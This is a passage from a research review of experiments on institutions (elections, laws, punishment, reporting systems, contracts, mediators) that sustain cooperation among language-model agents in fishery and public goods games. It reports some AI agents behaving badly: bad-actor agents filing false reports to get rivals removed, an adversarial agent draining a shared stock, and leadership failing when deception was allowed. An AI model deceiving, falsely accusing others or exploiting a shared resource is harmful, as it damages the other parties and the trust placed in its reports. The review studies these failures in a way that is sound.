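| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | Elected | 90 | 5.6 | 161 |

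In both sets, every leaderless group failed and most groups with elected leaders survived. The leaderless groups of 20 emptied the resource in the first cycle of every run.

This is not a clear reversal, because the agents' characters changed along with the elections. All agents in the leaderless groups had neutral instructions, while half the agents in an eight-member elected group had a character of their own. An altruist may take less fish whether or not it holds office.

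The four candidates' equal shares of the sustainable harvest would total 25 units a cycle. In GPT-4o groups whose candidates leaned altruistic, the four together took about 17 units, and 90 percent of the groups survived. In GPT-4o groups whose candidates leaned competitive, they took about 28, and half the groups still survived. The leaders' own restraint therefore helped, but it cannot account for the whole effect. Some of the rest may come from the leader's report, which gave agents information as well as guidance.

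Elections mattered largely because they determined who led the group. With GPT-4o, groups under an appointed prosocial leader survived 90 percent of the time and harvested 221 units, more than the average elected group. Groups under an appointed competitive leader never survived. Voters usually favoured altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. Elections were a fairly good way to avoid a bad leader when nobody knew the candidates' characters in advance, but they were unnecessary if the group was already sure of a prosocial leader.

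An agenda without enforcement also allowed free riding. In groups with one candidate of each character, the competitive candidate took 11.5 units a cycle and the altruist took 4.7. On a scale where 1 means equal harvests, groups with an elected leader averaged 0.79 and groups with an appointed prosocial leader averaged 0.97. Leadership also became less reliable when the prompts allowed deception, with survival in the competitive-leaning groups falling from 50 to 10 percent.

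### Returning a greedy outsider's catch

Leaders who can only persuade can do little about an agent that ignores persuasion. Piatti and colleagues tested such an agent, a greedy newcomer told to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. It joined four agents that had already had three months to settle on a sustainable catch. All five fishery runs still survived. In one of them, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then reduced it after talking to the others. None of the five pasture groups survived.

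*Restitution Over Deterrence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a more destructive outsider. This single adversarial agent reduced the fish stock to zero within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the rest of the group. The researchers then introduced a formal vote in which a majority could sanction an agent by returning its catch directly to the lake. Groups with this rule did 2.7 to 4.3 times better, and this held across four model families with eight random seeds.

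Expelling the outsider or returning its catch later was less effective. GovSim's arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the lake is full, four agents take 10 tons each and the outsider takes 50. Only 10 tons remain, and they grow to 20. The outcome then depends on what the group does:

- If the 50 tons go back before the fish reproduce, the lake holds 60 tons and refills to 100. The outsider's fishing has no lasting effect.
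- If the same 50 tons go back a month later, they join a stock that has grown to only 20. The lake then holds 70 tons instead of 100.
- If the group expels the outsider and leaves its catch outside the lake, 20 tons remain. The others would have to stop fishing for three months before the lake was full again.

If the outsider had taken the last 60 tons, the group would have had an empty lake even after the expulsion. Expulsion prevents the next large catch, but in a fishery where the stock doubles every month, one such catch can ruin the group.

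Returning the catch also creates different incentives from expulsion. An outsider gains nothing by overfishing if it immediately loses its whole catch, but if it expects to be expelled, it can still take as much as possible before it leaves. The threat of expulsion also does little to deter an agent that does not value its future in the group. A fine, the usual sanction in games where players contribute to a common fund, would not return the fish to the water either.

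The voting rule depends on two favourable conditions. The simulated fish can return to the lake alive, whereas a real catch usually cannot, and the lone greedy agent cannot win a vote. A greedy majority could refuse to sanction its own members or confiscate an honest agent's catch, but the experiment does not test this because it has only one adversary.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, relied less on the rule and partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. *Restitution Over Deterrence* cites this contrast as evidence that formal enforcement works because it does not depend on the agents responding to social pressure.

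*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* comes close to testing prevention rather than punishment. In one version, a boss chooses last, as the king does, but can take at most $30. With GPT-5, all five groups with a boss survived and all five with a king failed.

Across the eleven models, the boss version reduced survival by 34.5 percent compared with groups of equals, about half the reduction in the king version. The limit was too loose to protect every group, because four agents taking $30 each could still empty the $120 pool. Guaranteeing that the pool refilled would have required a limit of $15 each. GPT-4o-mini's groups failed in every run, with or without the limit on the last agent.

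### Laws that the agents write

Agents in Faulkner and colleagues' experiment voted for someone to advise them, while those in Rehm's simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, vote on laws that the simulation software enforces. After each harvest, the five agents discuss their situation, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents and a shared treasury, or remove a member from the group.

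The simulation first runs each proposal on a copy of the current state. It rejects laws that create resources from nothing or set catch limits so low that agents would starve. A rejected proposal's author has two chances to fix it. The agents then see a summary of the law and its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again every round. Agents in the comparison groups can talk but cannot make laws.

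Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral, running each model five times in each condition, for 40 runs per condition. The lake's capacity stayed at 100, fell to 65 or fell to 56. When it fell to 65, plentiful fish early on made up for the later shortage, so the total supply over twelve rounds exactly matched what five agents needed. At 56, the group could not feed everyone by fishing alone.

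The main measure is whether a group completed twelve rounds without anyone starving. A run counts as a success even if the group expelled some members. The last column of the table includes runs in which agents starved but at least one was still active at the end.

| Lake capacity | Condition | Nobody starved, % of runs | Someone lasted 12 rounds, % of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No laws | 52.5 | 72.5 |
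| 100 | Laws | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Falls to 65 | No laws | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Falls to 65 | Laws | 5.0 | 22.5 |
| Falls to 56 | No laws | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Falls to 56 | Laws | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| Falls to 56 | Laws, extended reasoning | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Falls to 56 | Laws, treasury of 100 units | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Falls to 56 | Laws, single ruler | 15.0 | 27.5 |

On the largest lake, 30 of 40 runs succeeded with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without them. Rehm paired runs that had the same model and random seed. Outcomes differed in 15 pairs, and the group with laws did better in 12 of them. If laws had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5 percent of the time (*p* = .035). But this was one of six comparisons of groups with and without laws, and correcting for that raises *p* to .211. The benefit is therefore plausible but uncertain. Five of the eight models did better with laws, and only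 Mistral Small 4 did worse.

If the benefit is real, laws raised the share of groups that succeeded, which was already slightly more than half without them. On the two shrinking lakes, laws made no significant difference to survival.

Across the three lakes, the agents made 2,171 proposals under the ordinary voting system and enacted 531. Catch limits were the most common type and passed 35.4 percent of the time. Transfers of resources to members in need passed 23.4 percent of the time. Proposals to immediately expel named agents made up 16.9 percent of the total, but only 1.6 percent of them passed.

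Rehm concludes that agents on the smallest lake often drafted laws that could have saved the group, then voted them down. Of the 118 proposals there to expel named agents, 91 would have removed at least two at once. Agents facing removal voted yes 6 percent of the time, and those who would have stayed voted yes 18 percent of the time. One of the 91 passed. It removed four members, including its author, and three of the four voted for it. The group that passed it was the only one in the ordinary voting condition to complete the run without starvation.

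Agents also voted differently depending on how an expulsion was presented. In a controlled replay, one law passed 8 percent of the time when the ballot named the agent to be expelled and 55 percent of the time when the removal would happen later. On the smallest lake, agents accepted their own removal 91 percent of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5 percent of the time after reading one about self-interest.

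To test whether voting was the main obstacle, Rehm let one agent enact any valid proposal regardless of the vote. Every expulsion law then passed, but only 6 of 40 groups avoided starvation, compared with one under majority voting. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .062).

The single ruler also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than a majority did (3.27 compared with 3.73), so the experiment can't separate the effect of concentrated power from the effect of having fewer laws, though it does indicate that removing the vote is not enough.

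Extended reasoning, which gave the models more room to think before proposing and deciding, raised the number of successful groups to 11 (*p* = .006). These groups enacted 10.62 laws per run, and all 11 successes involved expelling members. Agents proposed and approved expulsion more often. Rehm's measure of overfishing also fell from 57.7 to 35.0 percent, so better decisions about the catch may have contributed too.

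A shared treasury of 100 units also produced 11 successes (*p* = .002), but ten of those groups kept all five members. The agents could see the treasury and had to pass laws to distribute it, which they did, and they almost stopped proposing expulsions. The two conditions have the same success rate only because Rehm's main measure counts a group as successful whether it feeds everyone or expels members to feed the rest.

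All 7 groups whose first expulsion came in the opening three rounds avoided starvation, compared with 1 of the 6 whose first expulsion came in the seventh round or later. This is consistent with a shrinking stock, since each round of overfishing reduces the number of agents the lake can feed. But groups that acted early may also have been better managed in other ways, and Rehm treats the pattern as suggestive.

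### Where rules stop helping

The rules that reversed a collapse applied to resources that could have supported their users without the group losing a member or finding another source of food. Elected leaders probably helped agents settle on a harvest that had always been possible. The vote to return a catch protected a stock that would have regrown if one agent had left it alone.

On Rehm's smallest lake, no fishing rule could prevent starvation. A catch limit can change who gets the 28 units, but it cannot sustain a larger catch. Groups could avoid starvation only by having fewer members or using food from outside the lake, and the successful groups did one or the other.

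Physical scarcity does not explain all the failures, however. The treasury of 100 units was more than the 84 needed to cover the shortage for an entire run, yet 29 of the 40 groups that had it failed. On the middle lake, early savings could have covered the later shortage, though with no margin for error, and 38 of 40 groups failed both with and without laws.

Newer models also depleted a shared energy reserve when they could have avoided it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the goal of maintaining their own electricity supply, with no way to communicate or make rules. The researchers kept demand the same and varied only how quickly the reserve renewed itself. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when its maximum renewal could cover their demand, but overdrew it when demand exceeded that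 level by 10 or 20 percent.

Those agents could have cut some of their electricity use, and the researchers calculated that a sustainable path was still possible. The agents behaved as if they gave too little weight to later supply. A rule limiting withdrawals could have helped by leaving more energy for later rounds. In Rehm's simulation, the agents could make such rules, but they had to recognise the coming shortage and agree on a response while the lake could still feed most of them.

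## Punishment and reward in public goods games

In a public goods game, agents decide how much to give to a shared fund. The usual institution is peer punishment, which lets players pay to reduce the earnings of someone who gave too little. Economists have long tested it on people, and it generally raises contributions. The results for language models are less encouraging. Some models contribute a lot when punishment is available, but one study that ran the same game with and without punishment found slightly lower contributions with it.

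### The price of deterring a free rider

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pool. As in the *M3-BENCH* game, the program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and shares it equally, so an agent that contributes *c* tokens in a group of *n* earns

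20 − *c* + 1.6 × (all contributions in the group) / *n*

If all seven agents are in the same group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its contributor. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 20 × (1 − 1.6/7), or about 15.4 tokens, whatever the others do, and each of the other six loses about 4.6.

All agents then receive another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group can see each other's contributions and spend these tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the recipient. Members of the other group keep the extra 20. Each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and with 40 if nobody contributes or punishes.

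Five punishment tokens would take 15 from a free rider, which is not quite enough to cancel its gain. Six would take 18 and make free-riding unprofitable. If the other six agents pay one token each, each gains more than it paid once the free rider contributes fully for one round. But each would gain even more by letting the others pay, so punishment is itself a social dilemma. Punishment also destroys 24 tokens, the six paid and the 18 taken, while a full contribution adds only 12 to the group's earnings. The free rider therefore has to contribute fully for two rounds before the group recovers its loss.

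Rewards could create the same incentive without destroying tokens, since they only move them between agents. However, every full contributor would need 16 reward tokens that a free rider would not get, and the agents would have to pay these every round, whereas a threat of punishment uses no tokens while everyone contributes.

Peer punishment can work only if agents pay for it, aim it at free riders and respond when they are the targets. The first two requirements can be combined into one condition. Suppose a free rider expects to receive *F* punishment tokens and a full contributor expects *C*. Free-riding earns less than contributing fully only if 3 × (*F* − *C*) exceeds 15.4, so the free rider must expect at least 5.2 more tokens than the contributor. If a group punishes everyone equally, its members pay for punishment that doesn't deter free-riding.

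### People and models choosing a group

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game on a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which 84 people played for 30 rounds in seven populations of 12. Each person chose every round between a group with sanctions and one without. By the last round, 92.9 percent were choosing the sanctioning group. Its members contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while members of the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

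Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria for a successful replication. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, the sanctioning group contributed far more than the group without sanctions but did not earn significantly more. Oxford's sanctioning group contributed an average of 14.4 tokens, which would have earned each member about 48.6 if nobody had punished. Members earned 42.6, compared with 41.3 in the group without sanctions, so punishment used up most of the gain from cooperation.

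The table compares the language models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study with the people in the 2006 experiment. The human figure for choosing the sanctioning group comes from the final round, and the other figures are averages over the game.

| Players | Tokens contributed | Chose the sanctioning group, % | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9 | 1.66 | – |
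| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5 | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100.0 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Llama's agents contributed about as much as the people did and nearly always chose the sanctioning group. The models trained to reason before answering contributed less, and o1-mini's agents mostly kept their tokens and avoided the sanctioning group. With medium reasoning, o3-mini's agents always chose the sanctioning group but still contributed only about half their tokens.

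People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Since rewards only transfer tokens between players, average earnings without punishment would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. For o3-mini with high reasoning, that is 47.5 tokens, but its agents earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. The 37.0 figure comes from a single run, whereas the other models in the table had five.

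The threat of punishment doesn't seem to explain Llama's high contributions. In another run, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had each punishment token remove 1 token instead of 3, so deterring a free rider would have required 16 punishment tokens rather than 6. Llama's agents contributed 18.8 tokens on average, almost the same as before. When the researchers instead raised the cost of a punishment token from 1 to 3, the agents contributed 18.5. One Llama agent explained that a large contribution would increase the pool and might earn the agent rewards.

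The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the option to punish on contributions, because the agents chose their own group, and agents inclined to contribute may also be inclined to join others who can reward them. The runs date from early 2025 and used models that are now old. Some 2026 models defect in social dilemmas with no mechanism to support cooperation.

### The same game with and without punishment

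Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the game with and without a punishment stage. Groups of four agents played ten rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and each token in the pool returned 0.4 to every member, so an agent earned 12 more tokens by keeping everything than by contributing everything. In the punishment version, agents then saw what the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten points, with each point costing the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Five points in total from the other three agents were enough to make free-riding unprofitable.

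All the agents ran on Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the average contribution in the last round, alongside the human figures that Teo takes from earlier experiments.

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | +12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 |
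| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Among people, punishment reverses a decline in contributions. Without it, their contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round in the data Teo used. The models' contributions rose slightly on average over the ten rounds, so there was no decline for punishment to stop. But even the most generous agents left more than four tokens out of the pool, and punishment did not get them to contribute those tokens.

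One reason may be that several of the models punished the wrong agents. Teo found that agents in the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models received between 0.4 and 0.6 more punishment points for each extra token they contributed. A 1.5B agent already lost 0.6 tokens on balance for each token it contributed, and the extra punishment took away another 1.9. Punishment therefore made free-riding even more profitable relative to contributing.

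Some people also punish generous contributors, and one explanation is that free riders are taking revenge on those who punished them. Teo found almost no relationship between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. The 1.5B and 14B models also punished high contributors in the first round, when no one had yet been punished.

The 32B model was better at directing punishment at low contributors. Each extra token an agent contributed reduced its punishment by about 0.25 points, which saved it 0.75 tokens. Contributing that token meant a net loss of 0.6 tokens before punishment, so agents did slightly better by contributing than by free-riding. They still did not contribute more, so at this size the failure seems to lie in how agents responded to punishment. This fits Teo's broader finding that these models tend to pick a level of cooperation and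 adjust it little in response to what happens during the game.

Teo treats the results on who was punished as provisional because they varied with model size and prompt wording. The program also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so it may have missed some punishments.

The drop in contributions is not robust either. Teo renamed the points "deductions", "fees", "points" or "punishment" without changing their effects, and found that contributions did not consistently rise or fall as the words became milder. He concludes that the cost of sanctions, rather than their name, lowers contributions. But with the 14B model, final contributions ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens depending on the name, a larger difference than punishment itself made. With the 7B model, calling the points "fees" raised contributions to 16.0, slightly above the 15.6 without punishment.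 The evidence that punishment failed to produce anything like the increase seen in humans is stronger than the evidence that it lowers contributions.

The goal agents are given also matters. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) used a similar four-player game in which agents could punish one another. When agents were instructed to maximise their final earnings, contributions stayed near zero. An agent that follows this instruction narrowly has little reason to pay for a punishment that mostly benefits others. However, *Outraged AI* compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults as observers who pay to punish unfairness towards someone else, and found that the models gave emotion priority over cost.

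Newer models may be able to predict how people react to punishment without reacting that way themselves. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 30 classic social experiments. The models first predicted the direction of each human result and then played the participants. In the behavioural economics experiments, they scored an average of 0.84 for prediction and 0.30 for simulation, on a scale from −1 (every result in the wrong direction) to 1 (every result in the right direction). Giving the best model its own prediction before the simulation did not significantly improve its overall score.

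Softer sanctions also produced little response. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) replaced fines with ratings in a public goods game for twelve agents, split into groups of four. The agents rated their groupmates after each round, and low ratings made it harder to join a good group later and could eventually lead to exclusion. Agents that contributed less than their groupmates received worse ratings but barely increased their contributions in the next round. They adjusted much more when the groups could talk, just as conversation accounted for most of the improvement in cooperation in Ostrom's experiments.

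### Agreeing on what to punish

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let agents choose their own standard for who deserves punishment. The game is again a shared fishery, where agents decide how much effort to put into fishing and must eat a fixed amount each round. They can give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent, and they can see how some of the others have fared and imitate the successful ones. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a norm and the group adopts one by vote. The norm is a declared rule, which the simulation enforces only by allowing agents to punish. A run ends in collapse when the stock falls to a minimum level or the first agent starves.

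Gupta and colleagues first tested the game with ten simple programmed agents. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation faded faster and the fish stock ran down sooner. Heavier penalties generally helped groups last longer when the fish grew back at a moderate rate, though doubling a penalty did not double survival time. These agents punished only those that had exceeded the group's limit, and they tended to copy agents that were doing well. The program therefore guaranteed that punishment was directed only at overusers and that agents responded to penalties, neither of which is certain with language models.

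The experiments with language models removed the vote, the information about how others had fared, or both, but did not vary or remove punishment. The groups ran on DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B for up to 50 rounds.

| What agents had besides punishment | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither a vote nor information about others | 16.2 |
| Information about others only | 17.6 |
| A vote on a norm only | 27.1 |
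| Both | about 23 |

The last figure follows from the overall average of 21.0 if each condition had the same number of runs. Groups could punish in all four conditions, so being able to punish was not enough for them to survive long. Voting helped more than imitating others, which may have spread overfishing by making it look successful. But the benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups survived 16.7 rounds on average, and groups of the other two models survived 32.3.

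Gupta and colleagues also compared seven models in the full game. When fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups lasted significantly longer than all the others and often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically ended after about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1's agents revised their norms early, then cautiously raised the recommended fishing effort towards the end. GPT-4o's agents hardly changed their norms. Because agents have to eat, a group can fail by fishing too little as well as too much, so a cautious norm that never changes can also lead to collapse.

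When fish grew back slowly, groups of agents running on larger models lasted longer if they began with altruistic norms, while groups running on smaller models collapsed early whatever norms they began with. All of these groups could punish, so the differences may reflect how well each model managed a fishery more than how well it used sanctions.

### Removing agents that others report

A sanction that removes offenders can work without changing their behaviour, but it depends on removing the right agents. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this problem in three simulated settings. In one, agents market products on social media and compete for votes from simulated users. In another, rival chatbots compete for users' preferences. The third is a fishery adapted from GovSim. Each setting has written norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and agents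 can report one another for breaking them. A removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

Half the agents in each simulation were cooperative and half were bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt trained some of the bad actors on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the simulations. They prompted others to win at all costs, and in some versions they also hinted at abusing the reporting system or explicitly told the agents to do it.

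In the simplest system, a single report removed the reported agent. The bad actors soon used reports against their competitors. Those trained on bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, although nobody had trained or told them to, and cooperative agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Removing an overfisher there protects everyone's catch, including the reporter's, whereas removing any rival in the other settings leaves more customers for the rest. When Ye and Steinhardt prompted the bad actors to be aggressive instead, false reports removed most agents from the fishery within three rounds.

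Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to make reports more reliable. The first had a small language model check each report before removing anyone. The second also removed the reporter if the check failed. The other two gave every agent a reputation, which determined how much its reports counted towards triggering a check. An agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones had a reputation of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

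A new agent's reputation starts at 2/3, high enough for its first report to trigger a check. But an agent can offset false reports with valid ones. After five of each, its reputation is still 7/13, or 0.54. The final system therefore makes each false report count more than the last. If the first counts as three, the second as six and so on, five false reports add 45 to the denominator instead of 5, and the same agent's reputation falls to 7/53, or 0.13.

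The table shows how well each system distinguished agents that broke the norms from those that did not. A score of 1 is equivalent to removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The first three columns cover bad actors trained on unrelated bad advice and code. The last column covers chatbot agents told to abuse the reporting system.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Chatbots told to abuse reports |
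|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| Reputation with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

Removing false reporters worked very well when bad actors filed false reports constantly. When bad actors were less blatant, this rule could do worse than chance, because it also removed cooperative agents that had made an honest mistake or whose accurate report the checker had wrongly rejected. Reputation with escalating penalties was the most dependable system, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor. Under that system, a false report reduces an agent's influence, but an agent can be removed only if another agent reports it.

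Third parties have also helped people aim sanctions. In an experiment by the economist Ernst Fehr and co-authors, the punishment of cooperative members almost disappeared when judges decided whom to sanction. Ye and Steinhardt's checker plays a similar role, but they did not test what happens if an agent tries to deceive or manipulate it.

Ye and Steinhardt's scores measure whether a system removes the right agents, which is only part of an institution's purpose. They compared the systems with one another but not with a version without reporting, so the experiment cannot show how much enforcement reduced deceptive advertising or prolonged the life of the fishery.

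## Contracts and mediators in social dilemmas

Fines and expulsions punish an agent after it has misbehaved, and other agents must pay for them or report the offender honestly. Contracts and mediators change an agent's incentives before it acts. A contract commits the parties to enforced payments between them that depend on what they do. A mediator is a third party that acts for agents who delegate their decision to it, following a plan announced beforehand. In experiments where a program enforced every agreement perfectly and at no cost, language models that almost always defected in one-off social dilemmas cooperated most of the time once they could use either contracts or mediators.

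### Two changes to the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting therefore raises a player's own score by 1 point and lowers the other's by 2, whatever the other does.

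Suppose both players have signed a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. The table shows what one player earns.

| Player's choice | No contract, other cooperates | No contract, other defects | Contract, other cooperates | Contract, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lone defector still earns 3 but hands over 2 to the cooperator. If both defect, the two payments cancel and each player keeps 1. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

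Other payments work too. If a defector pays the other player *p* points, then against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − *p*. Against a defector, cooperating earns *p* and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is better in both cases when *p* is greater than 1. Nobody pays when both cooperate, and any payment transfers points between players, whereas punishment in public goods games destroys them.

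A mediator lets each player delegate its move instead of choosing to cooperate or defect itself, without changing the payoffs. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone.

| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

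Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 1 point more if the other player also delegates. This depends on the mediator defecting on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If it cooperated instead, defecting against a delegator would earn 3, and the original dilemma would return.

The contract gives a player a reason to cooperate even if it expects the other to defect. With the mediator, a player that expects the other to defect earns 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection can persist. But if the contract takes effect only when both players sign, a player that expects the other to refuse earns the same whether or not it signs.

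### Contracts between trained agents

Researchers added contracts to reinforcement learning before they tried them with language models. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let one agent propose a contract before the game began. The contract took effect only if all the other agents accepted it.

They proved that, with this addition, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each player's plan is its best response at every stage, including stages the players never reach. The proof assumes that agents can observe everything that happens, that contracts can attach payments to a wide enough range of behaviour, and that nobody can break a contract after accepting it.

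With two players, the responder has no reason to refuse a contract that leaves it at least as well off as playing without one. The proposer keeps the rest, so it does best with a contract that makes the total as large as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the players get 2 points between them if both defect and 4 if both cooperate. The proposer can offer the contract against defection with an added fee of 1 point that the responder owes in every case. Both players then cooperate, and the proposer ends with 3 points and the responder with 1, the same as the responder would have had without a contract.

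The guarantee therefore covers the total but not how it is divided, and in theory the proposer takes the whole gain. Requiring acceptance also matters. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that players who can each promise payments unilaterally will not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Christoffersen and his co-authors trained agents in five kinds of game. Contracts generally raised the group's total reward, except in the two-agent version of Harvest, an apple-gathering game. Two agents may have had little need for a contract there. In a similar orchard that Willis and colleagues studied, groups of two to four harvested well without any added rule.

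Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, gave contracts to language-model agents in Minecraft and found preliminary evidence that the contracts helped. CoopEval was the first study to compare contracts with several other ways of sustaining cooperation.

### Four games and six models

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues used three other games:

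- In the public goods game, three players have 1 point each and the multiplier is 1.5, so each player gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Naming 4 against a rival's 5 earns 6 instead of 5, and the same temptation at each step drives both prices down to 2.
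- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, whose business quadruples it. Without seeing that decision, the second player chooses whether to share the returns. Both earn 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, they earn 0 and 20.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own total points. The prompts omitted the games' familiar names and labelled the actions "A0", "A1" and so on, which made it harder for a model to repeat a textbook answer or identify the virtuous action by its name.

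Each agent first designed a contract or a mediator. A contract set a positive or negative payment for each action, which was the same for every player who chose that action. A mediator specified which action it would take for the players who delegated to it, depending on how many did. Each agent then approved as many proposals as it liked, and the program picked the one with the most approvals, breaking ties at random. A winning contract took effect only if every player signed it. If a mediator won, each player decided separately whether to delegate to it.

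Tewolde and colleagues also tested repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players faced each other repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one, and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each agent met new partners every round and saw a record of how those partners had played before. In one version, the record also showed how the partners' earlier partners had played.

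None of these additions took away an action or put extra points into the game.

### From defection to cooperation

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are rescaled from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Addition to the game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
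|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Reputation, longer record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Mediators | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Without any added mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated about half the time, though it contributed in only about a fifth of public goods games. Models without reasoning also defected here, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had found that reasoning models in particular tend to free-ride.

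The baseline is weak evidence of the models' character, because an agent told to maximise its own points in a single round is following instructions when it defects. Without an institution, Claude agents mostly defected in CoopEval but cooperated every time in the contribution game of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. The two studies used different games, prompts and versions of Claude.

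Contracts and mediators reversed this baseline result, even though the models, the underlying games and the instruction to maximise points stayed the same. The agents' written reasoning suggests that incentives were responsible, since the most common justifications were maximising their own points and finding an equilibrium. But Tewolde and colleagues did not test an unenforced contract, so they cannot separate the effect of the payments from the effect of discussing terms in proposals and votes.

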